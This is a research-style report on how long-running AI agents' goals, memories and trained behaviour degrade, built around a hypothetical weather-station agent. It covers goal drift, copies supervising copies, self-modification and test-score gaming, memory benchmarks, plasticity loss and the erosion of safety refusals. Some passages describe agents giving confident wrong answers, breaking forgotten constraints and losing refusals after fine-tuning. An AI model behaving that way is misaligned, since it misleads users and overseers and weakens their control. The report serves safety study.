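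Even a separately stored goal depends on the concepts used to express it. Suppose the agent's goal is to protect the station, and a storm destroys half the buildings and buries the rest. The agent's understanding of "the station" determines whether the goal now covers the buried instruments, the generator or the ten years of records. If that understanding changes, so does the goal. Finnveden and colleagues consider this kind of drift especially hard to handle. They think it plausible that drift would be exceptionally rare, but admit they can't identify and rule out every possible source.

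Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, is more doubtful. He thinks advanced AI may consist of many interacting parts with no overall utility function, and so no single goal to store. He also points out that software is much easier to edit than a brain, so its goals could drift faster than human ones unless someone worked hard to prevent it. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks an AI might drift much less internally if its values were in small modules, stored redundantly and insulated from changes elsewhere. Hanson still expects competition between AIs to change which values prevail, but a station with only one agent would not face that pressure.

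### Consulting earlier copies

Finnveden and colleagues propose a remedy that works even if individual AI systems sometimes drift. An institution would keep the original version of an AI and start a fresh copy whenever it faced a new kind of situation or an important decision. The copy would have had no chance to drift, and the institution would tell it only what it needed to make a judgement.

Because the briefing might influence a copy's judgement, the institution starts several copies, gives them the facts in different orders and lets them discuss the answer. If their conclusions depend on the order, something irrelevant is affecting them. If the copies still can't agree, the institution can choose a safe option and avoid similar questions in future. An extremely cautious institution could stop all technological and philosophical progress so that its AI systems would never face a question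 they hadn't already considered. For routine work, the institution often returns its AI systems to a well-tested state. Some jobs require systems with long experience, and copies with less experience supervise these systems and block anything catastrophic.

Voting between copies works best against random errors. If each of three copies independently has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a question, the majority will be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. If all three share a blind spot, voting does not help, and neither does repeating a test.

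At the station, a copy from the first day might well reject "Ignore low-oil alarm", because the note gives no reason for ignoring a warning about the engine. But it might also reject the accurate advice from session 40, since it would know nothing about the site's frosts. It would have to learn about the past ten years from records that the current agent wrote. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution with many AI systems to check such records, but the station has only one.

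Formation Research, a group that studies how harmful arrangements could become permanent, accepts the claim about digital storage but proposes restarts for nearly the opposite purpose, to loosen the control of an AI whose goals are bad. The group expects a restart to return the AI to an earlier configuration of goals and values that no longer fits the world. That mismatch would help against a digital dictator but would be a drawback in an agent at a weather station.

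### How small errors can grow

The theorem on realistic agents requires perfect optimisation. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if an agent is only nearly perfect. They define an ε-optimiser as an agent whose expected total utility, with later steps discounted, is within ε of the best possible. They proved that if such an agent can modify itself, its expected loss of future utility at step t can be as large as about

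min(ε ÷ γ^(t−1), 1 ÷ (1 − γ))

The second term is the most utility that any agent could obtain, so a loss of that size means the agent has become useless. The first term grows exponentially with time because of discounting. A loss of size L at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × L when discounted to step 1. The agent may lose a total of ε, also discounted to step 1, so L can be as large as ε ÷ γ^(t−1).

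For example, suppose each step is a day and the agent starts within 1 per cent of the maximum.

| Time since the start | Largest possible loss if γ = 0.99 | Largest possible loss if γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1% |
| 100 days | 2.7% | 1.1% |
| 1 year | 39% | 1.4% |
| 10 years | 100% | 39% |

Tětek and colleagues show that the limit is nearly attainable by constructing a series of policies, each of which hands control to the next. With γ at 0.99, the agent could work perfectly for 459 days and then never do anything useful again. Its score on the first day would still be within 1 per cent of perfect, because the useless years are too far off to affect it much. An agent that gives more weight to the future has less room to deteriorate.

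Tětek and colleagues also studied agents that optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs about the world or the wrong discount factor. These agents can lose utility, but the limit on the loss doesn't grow over time because they never choose a change that looks harmful by their own standards. If the utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, the agent never loses more than 2 per cent of the maximum utility. If the agent also makes even small optimisation errors, the loss can grow exponentially.

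This worst-case result assumes that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, and that nobody can correct it. Nobody can correct the station's agent either, but its ability to modify itself is limited. The result also doesn't show that a typical agent would deteriorate so badly, and Tětek and colleagues leave the analysis of probable behaviour to future work.

The result may also depend less on self-modification than it appears to. A fixed program with a built-in calendar would pass the same test on the first day even if it was set to work for 459 days and then stop. The loss grows because an agent's plans are tested only from the viewpoint of the first day. An agent that had to be within 1 per cent of the best possible on every day could not decay like this, even if it could modify itself.

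### Judging changes with changed judgement

An agent could test each change before accepting it, but small risks add up over many changes. Tomasik quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI will certainly go wrong over a billion self-modifications if each has its own chance of failure. If that chance were 1 in 100 million and the failures were independent, the AI would make all billion changes safely only about once in 22,000 attempts. Yudkowsky's answer is an AI that proves each change correct. Tomasik thinks this would be extremely difficult with neural networks, because people often can't understand how they work.

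*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic check can accept every real improvement and reject every other proposed update, if the check must always finish and give a verdict. For any such check, someone could write an update that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. Adding randomness to the check doesn't solve the problem.

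A check can still be safe if it is allowed to reject some good updates. Rejecting every update would be perfectly safe, but the agent would never improve. An agent that shortens its notes is also unlikely to accidentally produce the kind of update someone would design to defeat the check.

A more practical worry is that tests have to end. Moser and colleagues show that a check with limited time can reliably find updates that improve a test score. But they also construct a series of updates in which every step raises the test score and lowers the agent's true performance. At the station, a test might simulate 30 days of work. Each update could save a little time by having the agent check the oil less often, which would raise the score even if the engine wore out in its third year.

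The problem gets worse if updates also change the standard used to assess later updates. Suppose an agent accepts any new version that is at least 99 per cent as good as the current one. After 100 updates, its performance could fall to 37 per cent of the original level, even though every update passed. A fixed baseline would prevent this, but only if the measure of performance is accurate, and an agent that can edit its own standards may change that measure too. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) therefore recommends rechecking earlier guarantees whenever a system changes the process that selects its future updates.

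*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that an agent can keep performing well in the short term while its edits to itself make later correction less effective. This could happen if it changes how it learns or which edits it accepts. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) describes a related danger. An agent can learn reliably from limited data only if the complexity of its models is limited. If the station's agent could add any number of rules, it might write a separate one for every frosty morning of its first winter, so its rules would fit that winter perfectly but predict the next one badly.

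### How present systems compare

Current agents meet the storage requirements well. Their weights and files are digital, so a computer can copy them exactly and detect a single wrong bit. If the weights are frozen, the network that interprets the instructions can stay as fixed as the instructions, and only the agent's memory and surroundings change.

Storing a goal exactly isn't enough to keep it fixed in present agents, because their goals aren't cleanly separated from their knowledge and skills. Even if the instruction file stays the same, the agent's interpretation of it depends on tendencies spread throughout the weights. Those tendencies come from the same training as the agent's knowledge and skills, and further training can change all of them together.

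Present agents do not optimise perfectly, so the theorem on realistic agents does not guarantee that their goals will stay fixed. They may not even have a consistent utility function to preserve. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* treats the formal results as conditional findings about idealised agents. It leaves open whether systems based on language models would keep their goals if they revised themselves many times. Experiments have already found goal drift in language-model agents during much shorter runs.

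Present agents probably vary most in foresight. A language model can easily explain why an agent that loves books should refuse to become an arsonist, yet miss how shortening its own notes could affect its goals, because that seems routine.

An agent usually doesn't choose the changes to its weights. A training algorithm calculates them from recent results, without checking whether the new version will still pursue the old goals. Omohundro's argument is weak in that case because it depends on the agent being able to refuse. An agent that sets its own training tasks has more influence over the changes, but it would need to predict side effects such as the loss of caution that Shao and colleagues observed.

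## Measurements of aging in software and in agents' memory

Since the 1990s, engineers have measured how running programs deteriorate. This work began with telephone billing software that deteriorated as it ran, even though its code stayed the same. The problem led Huang and colleagues to propose planned restarts in 1995. A year earlier, Parnas had used the phrase "software aging" for a different problem, the way programs get worse over the years as people keep modifying them. A learning agent is exposed to both problems because it runs for a long time and edits its own notes and tools.

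### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery protecting the air base had been running for over 100 hours and never engaged the missile. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, traces the failure to a timing error that grew the longer the battery ran.

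The Patriot tracked a missile by predicting where it would appear next. Its computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last radar detection to mark out a region of sky called the range gate, and ignored everything outside it. An error in the time therefore put the range gate in the wrong place.

The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, so it read 36,000 after an hour. To convert the count to seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, calculated that the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Each tick of the clock lost about 0.000000095 seconds, and these losses added up:

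| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The figures come from the GAO, and the distances correspond to a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. After about 20 hours of operation, the range gate had shifted by 50 per cent and the Patriot could no longer track a Scud.

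The rounding error caused the miss only in combination with an incomplete software update. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both pulse times are too small by one part in a million, so is the difference between them, and over one second that would misplace a Scud by only about 2 millimetres. Skeel found that programmers adapting the Patriot to fast missiles had written a more accurate time conversion but had added it at only some of the half-dozen places that needed it. The computer then subtracted a rounded time from an accurate one, so the errors no longer cancelled and the full 0.3433-second error entered the prediction.

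A partial correction had made a harmless error dangerous. Something similar could happen at the weather station if the agent found that its oil gauge read too high and corrected its new entries but not its old ones. Comparing the two would make it look as if a sound engine were losing oil.

Restarting the Patriot took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero, so a restart every few hours would have kept the error small. But the Army had designed the Patriot to stay in one place for only a few hours, and officials assumed that nobody ran it for eight hours or more. On 11 February they received Israeli data showing a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. Because the error grew in proportion to time, the Army could have worked out the 20-hour limit from this data with simple arithmetic, but GAO found that it never did. A message on 21 February warned users about "very long run times" without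 saying how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

The Israeli data came from recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their Patriots. American commanders had decided against recorders because they feared the devices might cause an unexpected shutdown. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so even a well-timed restart might not have saved the barracks.

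### Leaks in language-model servers

The Patriot's error grew at a fixed rate that engineers could calculate from the code. Most aging is harder to predict. A common form is the memory leak, in which a program allocates memory and never releases it.

Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, looked for leaks in the servers that run language models, which load a model once and then answer requests for days or months. They ran the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on three main set-ups for 36 hours each under heavy load, then added three variants, for a total of 216 hours. They tracked 34 measurements, including each server's private memory, which no other program shares.

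Private memory grew in all three main set-ups. It grew by 1.8 KB an hour in vLLM, a widely used server program, and by 31 KB an hour in a plain server with few optimisations. It grew fastest, by 157 KB an hour, in an older version of vLLM running inside Triton, NVIDIA's general-purpose server.

Users would have noticed almost none of this. Response times, output and the share of dropped requests stayed level, except that vLLM's typical response time rose by about 2 per cent over the whole run. Memory use on the graphics processors showed no significant trend either.

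All the servers performed the same calculations with the same model, so Cotroneo and Cukic conclude that the leaks come from the surrounding software. The variants suggest that combining the older vLLM engine with Triton makes the leak worse. Together they leaked 157 KB an hour, while the older engine on its own leaked 13 KB and the newer engine inside Triton leaked 5.9 KB. But the set-ups also used different releases of vLLM, so the engine may not be the only cause.

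The plain server leaked memory faster under light load, at 103 KB an hour, which suggests that its leak depends more on elapsed time than on the number of requests. But each set-up had only one run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

At 157 KB an hour, a server would lose about 110 MB in a month and nearly 14 GB in ten years, enough to fill the memory of a modest computer. Nobody can extend a 36-hour trend that far with confidence, especially since this server's memory use grew in sudden jumps of several megabytes. The leak would hardly matter at the weather station, where the agent shuts down every night and would lose less than 4 MB before each restart.

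### Separating a trend from noise

Memory use rises and falls all the time, so a higher reading at the end of a run is weak evidence of an upward trend. Cotroneo and Cukic used the Mann-Kendall test, which compares every reading with every later one. It scores +1 for each pair in which the later reading is higher and −1 for each pair in which it is lower. If there is no trend, the total should be close to zero.

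Suppose five hourly readings are 10, 12, 11, 13 and 15 MB. Nine of the ten pairs rise and one falls, so the total is 9 − 1 = 8. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders of these numbers give a total of 8 or more, so a random order would reach that total about 4 per cent of the time.

The test detects a trend but doesn't measure how steep it is. To measure the slope, Cotroneo and Cukic used the Theil-Sen estimate, which calculates the slope between every pair of readings and takes the median. In the example this is about 1.1 MB an hour. A single extreme reading has little effect on it. If the last reading were 150 instead of 15, the Theil-Sen slope would rise to 2, while the slope of an ordinary best-fit line would rise from 1.1 to 28.

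Simple versions of both methods treat every reading as independent evidence. But a server's memory use is almost the same as it was five seconds earlier, so if it rises by chance, hundreds of later readings will reflect that same rise. Similarly, thermometer readings taken every minute from dawn to noon would show hundreds of rising temperatures, but not whether the climate was warming.

In these runs, the correlation between neighbouring readings was about 0.99. As a rough rule, n readings with that correlation are equivalent to n × (1 − 0.99) ÷ (1 + 0.99) independent ones. A reading every five seconds for 36 hours gives 25,920 readings, equivalent to only about 130 independent ones. A test that treated all the readings as independent would understate the uncertainty by a factor of about 14 and find trends that weren't there. Cotroneo and Cukic therefore widened their margins of error.

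They also ran about 200 trend tests. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about ten would show a trend by chance even if nothing were changing, so they used a stricter procedure designed to keep false alarms to a tenth of reported trends.

The remaining margins are wide. The worst server's leak could be from 33 to 228 KB an hour, and the best server's from 0.7 to 23.8 KB. Even these ranges cover only variation within a single run. Daily test scores from the station's agent would have the same problem. The agent starts each day with nearly the same notes as the day before, so 3,650 scores would provide only as much information as far fewer independent ones.

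### Programs that language models write

An agent that writes its own tools may leave them running for years. In *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025) used Bolt, which generates programs with a language model, to write four small web applications. These were an image converter, a credit card password manager, a process monitor and a program that checks whether online services are available. All four passed functional tests.

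During 50 hours of constant requests, memory use rose for all four applications, by about 1.5 GB for the password manager. Response times rose for two and fell for the other two. Santos and colleagues do not describe any correction for correlated readings, so their statistical results probably look more certain than they are, but noise is unlikely to explain a steady rise of 1.5 GB.

Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues (2026), in *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications*, ran the same four kinds of application for 48 hours in three programming languages, using a different generator for each language. Memory use rose in 11 of the 12 cases, by between 1.3 and 4.4 MB an hour. They also tested three Python applications written by people, and memory use grew faster in all three than in the generated Python versions:

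| Application | Generated (MB per hour) | Human-written (MB per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Image converter | 3.7 | 8.2 |
| Process monitor | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Service checker | 2.8 | 5.0 |

This suggests that aging is an ordinary fault of long-running software rather than one specific to generated code. It doesn't show that people write leakier programs, because the paired applications did similar jobs in different ways and the measurements covered the memory of the whole server.

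Santos and colleagues examined the generated code and found likely causes of aging that a short test would miss. Some applications kept a record of every service they had ever checked, with no limit or expiry date. Others could leave temporary files behind when a conversion failed. A restart empties a computer's working memory but does not shrink a database on disk. An agent's notes also survive restarts, so their aging needs a different kind of measurement.

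### How AgingBench tests an agent's memory

AgingBench, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, tests whether agents with frozen weights can still answer questions about what they have been told. It divides aging into four mechanisms:

- Compression aging happens when an agent loses details as it shortens or rewrites its memory, as the station's agent lost the word "frost".
- Interference aging happens when similar entries crowd out the right one. An agent with notes on several pumps might look up the wrong pump.
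- Revision aging happens when a fact changes and the agent uses an old version, or can't work out something that depends on the whole history of changes.
- Maintenance aging happens when somebody does something to the agent, such as replacing its model, and it loses knowledge it already had.

The benchmark generates long series of conversations between a user and an assistant. Each series in the main experiments has 50 sessions, and the first eight contain facts such as the user's library membership number. Later sessions mention similar facts about other people, such as a cousin's membership number. At ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, the software freezes the memory, tests it with questions and marks the answers by a fixed rule. Longer series of 200 sessions vary one difficulty at a time, such as how often a fact changes. The questions are fair, because a strong model given the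 full transcript answered 99 per cent of them correctly.

A wrong answer could come from any stage of the process, so Zhu and colleagues ask the same question under three conditions. In the first, the agent uses its memory as normal. In the second, called perfect retrieval, the software gives the agent every relevant entry from that memory. In the third, called perfect context, the software gives it the relevant passages from the original conversations. In the second and third conditions, the software includes the misleading alternatives and does not say which entry is right.

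Suppose an agent scores 60 per cent normally, 75 per cent with perfect retrieval and 98 per cent with perfect context. Failures to find stored information then account for 15 of the 40 lost points, failures to store it properly for 23, and failures to use it for the other 2.

In one case, a user's budget app worked with ZephyrBank, while another person's app worked with StarlingBank. At session 50, Zhu and colleagues asked which bank the user's app worked with, and six of seven memory systems answered StarlingBank. Three of the six answered correctly when given perfect retrieval, so they needed better search. The other three answered correctly only with perfect context, because their memories no longer linked the user's app to its bank. One had stored "It integrates with a banking service known as StarlingBank" without recording what "it" was.

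A correct note can fail to help an agent because of the other notes around it. At session 50, the models had error rates of 3 per cent or less when they were given only the relevant passages. When Zhu and colleagues mixed those passages into the material that each agent's own memory had supplied, error rates rose to 20 per cent for one system and to between 8 and 14 per cent for four others.

### What different memories lose

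Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems. The table gives results for five of them with GPT-6 Luna, one of the more capable models in the study. All figures are percentages, and lower is better.

| Memory system | Facts missing at session 50 | Fall in accuracy on facts still stored | Changed facts answered with the wrong version | Extra facts lost after a change of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
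| Full transcripts with a search tool | 0 | 37 | 54 | 0 |
| Notebook that the model edits | 9 | 3 | 6 | 18 |
| Summary rewritten after every session | 56 | 21 | 13 | 24 |
| Latest session plus a summary of the rest | 97 | 17 | 4 | −1 |
| SimpleMem, which extracts notes and searches them | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0 |

Keeping every entry prevents loss but makes the right one harder to find. Summarising keeps the memory small and up to date but loses older facts. The test is severe in that each changing fact takes 24 different values within 50 sessions.

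A better model helps only with the steps that the model itself performs. The notebook lost 76 per cent of its facts when GPT-4o mini maintained it, 9 per cent with GPT-6 Luna and 1 per cent with Claude Haiku 5.5. With a searchable transcript, GPT-6 Luna answered 62 per cent of the factual questions correctly at session 50, only slightly more than GPT-4o mini's 58 per cent, because the search often failed to retrieve the right passage. The system that condensed older sessions into a short summary lost at least 88 per cent with all three models.

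The results for SimpleMem and the notebook show that a well-designed memory can age very little over 50 sessions. But the station would run for 3,650 sessions, and its notes file has a strict length limit, so it is more like the summaries than like SimpleMem or the notebook.

Zhu and colleagues traced how one summary lost a fact. In session 4, the user mentioned being loyal to a skincare brand called VelvetEssence. At session 8, this fact appeared 40 per cent of the way through GPT-6 Luna's summary. As the summary grew, the line moved towards the end, and by session 30 it was 93 per cent of the way through. Over the next five sessions, every rewrite exceeded the word limit, so the software cut off the end and the brand disappeared. The fact was lost because of its position, not because a model had judged it unimportant.

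GPT-4o mini also lost the same fact from its notebook. It first recorded the brand as a shop, and that error alone led it to answer later questions with a neighbour's favourite brand. Then, after session 24, it deleted 86 notes in a single update, leaving five.

Some facts are hard to recover even from a complete record. When a fact had taken 30 different values over 200 sessions, GPT-6 Luna, given the full transcript, correctly identified the current value 83 per cent of the time but correctly counted the values only 6 per cent of the time. An agent at the station would have similar trouble working out from its logs how many times the oil alarm had sounded. Zhu and colleagues suggest storing such information in a structured form and updating it at every change. An ordinary counter could do this for the alarm.

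### Wrong answers that look right

An agent that has lost a fact may not show it. When GPT-4o mini had searchable transcripts, it rarely said that it didn't know, and as similar facts accumulated, it increasingly gave a value that belonged to somebody else. This result may exaggerate the problem, because the instructions asked for only a name or a number, which discouraged the model from admitting ignorance.

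But the problem also appeared when Zhu and colleagues gave the agents ordinary tasks. For example, they asked for an email to the user's nutritionist about a meal plan instead of asking for the nutritionist's name. Accuracy fell, partly because the request gave fewer clues about what to look up. Most of the failed replies were drafts that looked complete but left out the name, used a placeholder or named the wrong person. In only a minority of them did the agent ask the user for the missing information.

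A user would probably notice an email addressed to the wrong nutritionist, but nobody at the station would notice a log entry that gives the wrong pump's service date.

### Replacing the model that keeps the notes

To test maintenance aging, Zhu and colleagues had one model build a memory over 30 sessions, then had another model maintain it while the original model continued to answer the questions. They compared the result with an otherwise identical run without the replacement, so the difference measures only the loss caused by the replacement.

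When GPT-4o mini took over a notebook from GPT-6 Luna, the notebook lost a further 18 per cent of its stored facts. The reverse change saved 21 per cent. Results varied widely between conversations, so these averages are rough. Memories that the model doesn't keep rewriting, such as the transcripts and SimpleMem's extracted notes, were almost unaffected.

Upgrading an agent's model can also damage its memory. Claude Haiku 4.5 preserved old facts fairly well when it folded past sessions into a summary, losing 30 per cent by session 50, whereas the newer Haiku 5.5 lost 88 per cent. When Haiku 5.5 took over a summary that Haiku 4.5 had built, it lost 64 per cent more of the stored facts than Haiku 4.5 would have. If the model keeps rewriting the memory, the memory tends to end up in the condition the new model would have produced by itself.

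Nobody would visit the station to install a new model, which removes the most obvious cause of maintenance aging. But the agent's harness might switch to a smaller model to save power in winter. If that model rewrote the agent's memory for even a few weeks, it could permanently remove details that the larger one had preserved for years.

### From forgotten facts to changed conduct

These studies measure resources and facts, not goals. A server that leaks memory gives the same answers until the memory runs out. The Patriot's task did not change during its 100 hours at Dhahran, and it failed because its computer searched the wrong part of the sky.

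Forgetting a constraint can change what an agent does, as Zhu and colleagues illustrate on the web page for an earlier version of AgingBench. In one example, a project's specification requires the PostgreSQL 15 database and forbids any other without written approval from a named person. After several rounds of summarising, the agent's memory contains only the fact that the project uses a relational database. When the user asks for a different database, the agent offers to set it up. In another example, a user with a shellfish allergy tells the agent that squid and octopus are also unsafe. Five sessions later, the agent approves an order of calamari, which is squid.

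In both examples, the agent may still be disposed to respect rules and allergies, since it would probably refuse the request if someone restored the missing sentence.

The earlier version also included a test in which agents' memory of constraints became less precise while their violation rate stayed at zero. An agent can break a forgotten rule only in a situation where the rule applies, so a rate of zero may mean that no such situation has come up yet.

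AgingBench's loss rates probably don't apply directly to constraints. Most of its facts are trivial details that the user mentions once, and a model might take more care to remember a safety rule than a brand of cosmetics. Real work also provides reminders, such as frost returning each winter. The harness can reload the original instructions every morning, so the constraints most at risk are those that the agent learned at the site and rarely needs.

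AgingBench does not measure changes in priorities. An agent that remembered every fact about the oil alarm would get full marks even if it had come to put uninterrupted measurements ahead of the engine.

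## Experiments on networks that keep training

The agents in AgingBench had frozen weights, so only their memories could change. If the weather station's agent also retrained its network on each day's records, it could lose habits that never appeared in its notes. In experiments, further training has weakened networks' old skills and safeguards, and has sometimes left them slower to learn anything new.

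### How new training changes an old behaviour

Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how far a network's outputs are from the desired ones. At each step, an algorithm calculates the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small increase in each weight. It then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ(k+1) = θ(k) − η × g_new

Here θ(k) is the full set of weights after k steps, g_new is the gradient on the current data, and η is the step size.

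An agent that once learned to shut the fuel valve when the smoke detector sounds may later train only on weather records. Each step of weather training changes the loss for the fire response by about −η × (g_old · g_new), where η is the learning rate and g_old and g_new are the gradients of the fire and weather losses. The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. The fire response improves if the gradients point in broadly the same direction and gets worse if they point in broadly opposite directions.

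If the network has learned the fire response as well as it can, g_old is zero and the effect depends on the next term of the expansion. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, write that term as

change in old loss ≈ ½ × Δθᵀ F Δθ

Δθ is the total movement of the weights. F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the old behaviour is to movement in each direction. *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two weights whose sensitivities are 9 and 1. Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the old loss by ½ × 9 × 0.1², or 0.045, while moving the second by the same amount raises it by 0.005. Because the movement is squared, doubling it for either weight quadruples the increase in loss.

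The update step has no term for the fire response, so it does not correct the damage. If the agent also practised fire drills, each step would include −η × g_old. Near the original weights, this term is about −η × FΔθ, which pulls the weights back more strongly the further they have moved.

Suppose each day's weather training pushes one sensitive weight by 0.001 in the same direction. After ten years the weight would have moved 3.65. If daily drills pulled it back by 1 per cent of its displacement, it would level off at 0.1, where the daily push equals the pull. The formula above then gives damage more than 1,000 times smaller than without drills. If the daily pushes had random directions, the typical displacement after ten years would be 0.06 without drills and 0.007 with them. A behaviour may survive without practice if it shares weights with one still in use, but this is not guaranteed.

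### Why unrelated training does harm

If training on an unrelated task moved a large model's weights at random, it would probably do little to disturb the few directions that matter for an old behaviour. In a model with 7 billion weights where 1,000 directions mattered, only about one part in 7 million of the squared movement would fall in those directions.

Springer and colleagues argue that even if training avoids the sensitive directions at first, it will not keep avoiding them, because the gradient turns as the weights move. In a simple case, weight a is harmless, weight b controls a refusal, and both start at zero. The new task's loss is −a + c × a × b. The slope in b is c × a, which is zero at first, so training changes only a. As a grows, the slope in b grows too, and training begins to move b as well. After time t, a is about t and b is about −c × t² ÷ 2. The old loss depends on the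 square of b, so it grows with the fourth power of t. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, which could make a slow change look like a sudden failure.

This result describes early training and assumes the model starts at its best on the old behaviour. Springer and colleagues tested other parts of the theory on two small models. They scored how far each round of training had moved the weights in safety-sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the score separated most dangerous datasets from the harmless ones. It failed for one dangerous dataset, and it was much less informative for LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights. They did not measure the fourth-power growth.

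### Networks that become slower to learn

A network can also lose its ability to learn new things, a problem called loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this by turning ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, into 2,000 tasks, which a network learned one after another. In each task, it learned to tell two classes of image apart by going through 1,200 examples 250 times. Its accuracy on new images fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a simple linear network.

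At smaller step sizes, accuracy rose over the first tasks before it fell, so someone running a short trial could have concluded that the network was getting better at learning. Dohare and colleagues found the same loss over sequences of up to 800 tasks, each using handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in a different way. Adam, a widely used training algorithm, made the loss worse, while a penalty on large weights reduced it.

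Agents that learn from rewards have the same problem. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) had an agent called Rainbow play a repeating cycle of Atari games, usually for 20 million frames at a time. Some runs lasted 50 days and included 2 billion interactions. When the agent came back to a game, it typically learned more slowly than before and ended with a worse score. It eventually did worse than the researchers' estimate for an agent that started from scratch at every switch.

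Each time the agent returned to the game Alien, fewer of the network's units were active. An inactive unit in this network passes back no gradient, so training can't adjust the weights that feed it. The weights therefore changed less and less, even though the loss was still large.

The results were milder when the agent switched between versions of a single game. It clearly lost plasticity in only one of the three games tested this way, Breakout. In Freeway, it recovered faster on later visits and exceeded its earlier scores. Abbas and colleagues averaged only five runs per result because each run took so long, and they present the work as a demonstration that such failures can happen. The changes at the weather station would probably be more like those between versions of one game, since its tenth winter has much in common with its first.

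### Gradual change and larger models

In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) questioned whether the sudden switches in these experiments had exaggerated the problem. In one test, each task required a network to memorise a new set of random labels for images of digits. With sudden switches, its accuracy fell from 100 per cent to the level of guessing after 50 tasks. When the labels changed in 50 small steps between tasks, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. Two steps gave a result in between.

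Their explanation is that a small change in the task moves the best weights only slightly, so training can follow them. They proved that this works however much the task changes in total, provided that each change is small enough and training settles before the next one. In their language tests, the intermediate stages mixed old examples with new ones, so some of the benefit may have come from continued training on the old ones. The station would face both gradual changes, such as the seasons, and sudden ones, such as a sensor failure.

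Plasticity loss can also occur without sudden change. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models on 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from each of eight languages in turn. After every cycle, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy.

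All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, but the decline began later in the larger ones. The two smallest, with 5 million and 12 million parameters outside their vocabulary tables, began to deteriorate after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million did so only after the seventh. The largest, with 314 million, at first improved by more than 1.5 per cent. Making a model ten times larger delayed the onset by less than a factor of ten. Models that trained on an unchanging mixture of languages also lost plasticity, which is evidence against sudden switches being the only cause.

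The amounts of data suggest that this problem might not affect the station within ten years. An agent that trained on a million tokens a day would take about 767 years to see the 280 billion tokens in seven cycles, and even the smallest models deteriorated only after 40 billion. But these figures come from varied text, and training many times on the same narrow records could do damage sooner. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also started with untrained models, whereas a deployed agent would already have had a lot of training.

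Learning also slows as old data accumulates. Many agents that learn from rewards store past experience in a replay buffer and train on samples from it. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, showed that if such an agent adds one batch per round and samples evenly, the newest batch supplies only 1/k of the gradient in round k. At the station, the latest day would have a weight of 1/365 after one year and 1/3,650 after ten. In most reward learning, a second term complicates this, because the agent's estimates of future reward also change and create new errors to correct. The theory also covers a loss of independent directions in which small changes to the weights can alter the outputs.

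Wu and colleagues counter the fading by sampling recent data more often, which improved learning in simulated robots and Atari games. A sample's weight falls steadily with age until it reaches a minimum. If the station's agent used this scheme with a one-year decline and a minimum of zero, the latest day would supply about 1/183 of the samples however long the run lasted. But a fire drill from the first winter would drop out of training after a year, so a scheme that helps the agent respond to new conditions can also remove the practice that maintains old behaviour.

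### Erosion of trained safeguards

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later training on harmless material can undo this. Researchers usually measure the damage with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model carries out.

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of safety training as catastrophic forgetting. They taught LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then trained it on 5,000 or 10,000 examples of one ordinary task. Attacks on the model succeeded 66.0 per cent of the time after it trained on maths problems and 46.4 per cent after programming, but only 6.2 per cent after judging whether film reviews were positive. All three datasets were harmless, so checking a dataset for harmful content doesn't show how much training on it will weaken a model's refusals.

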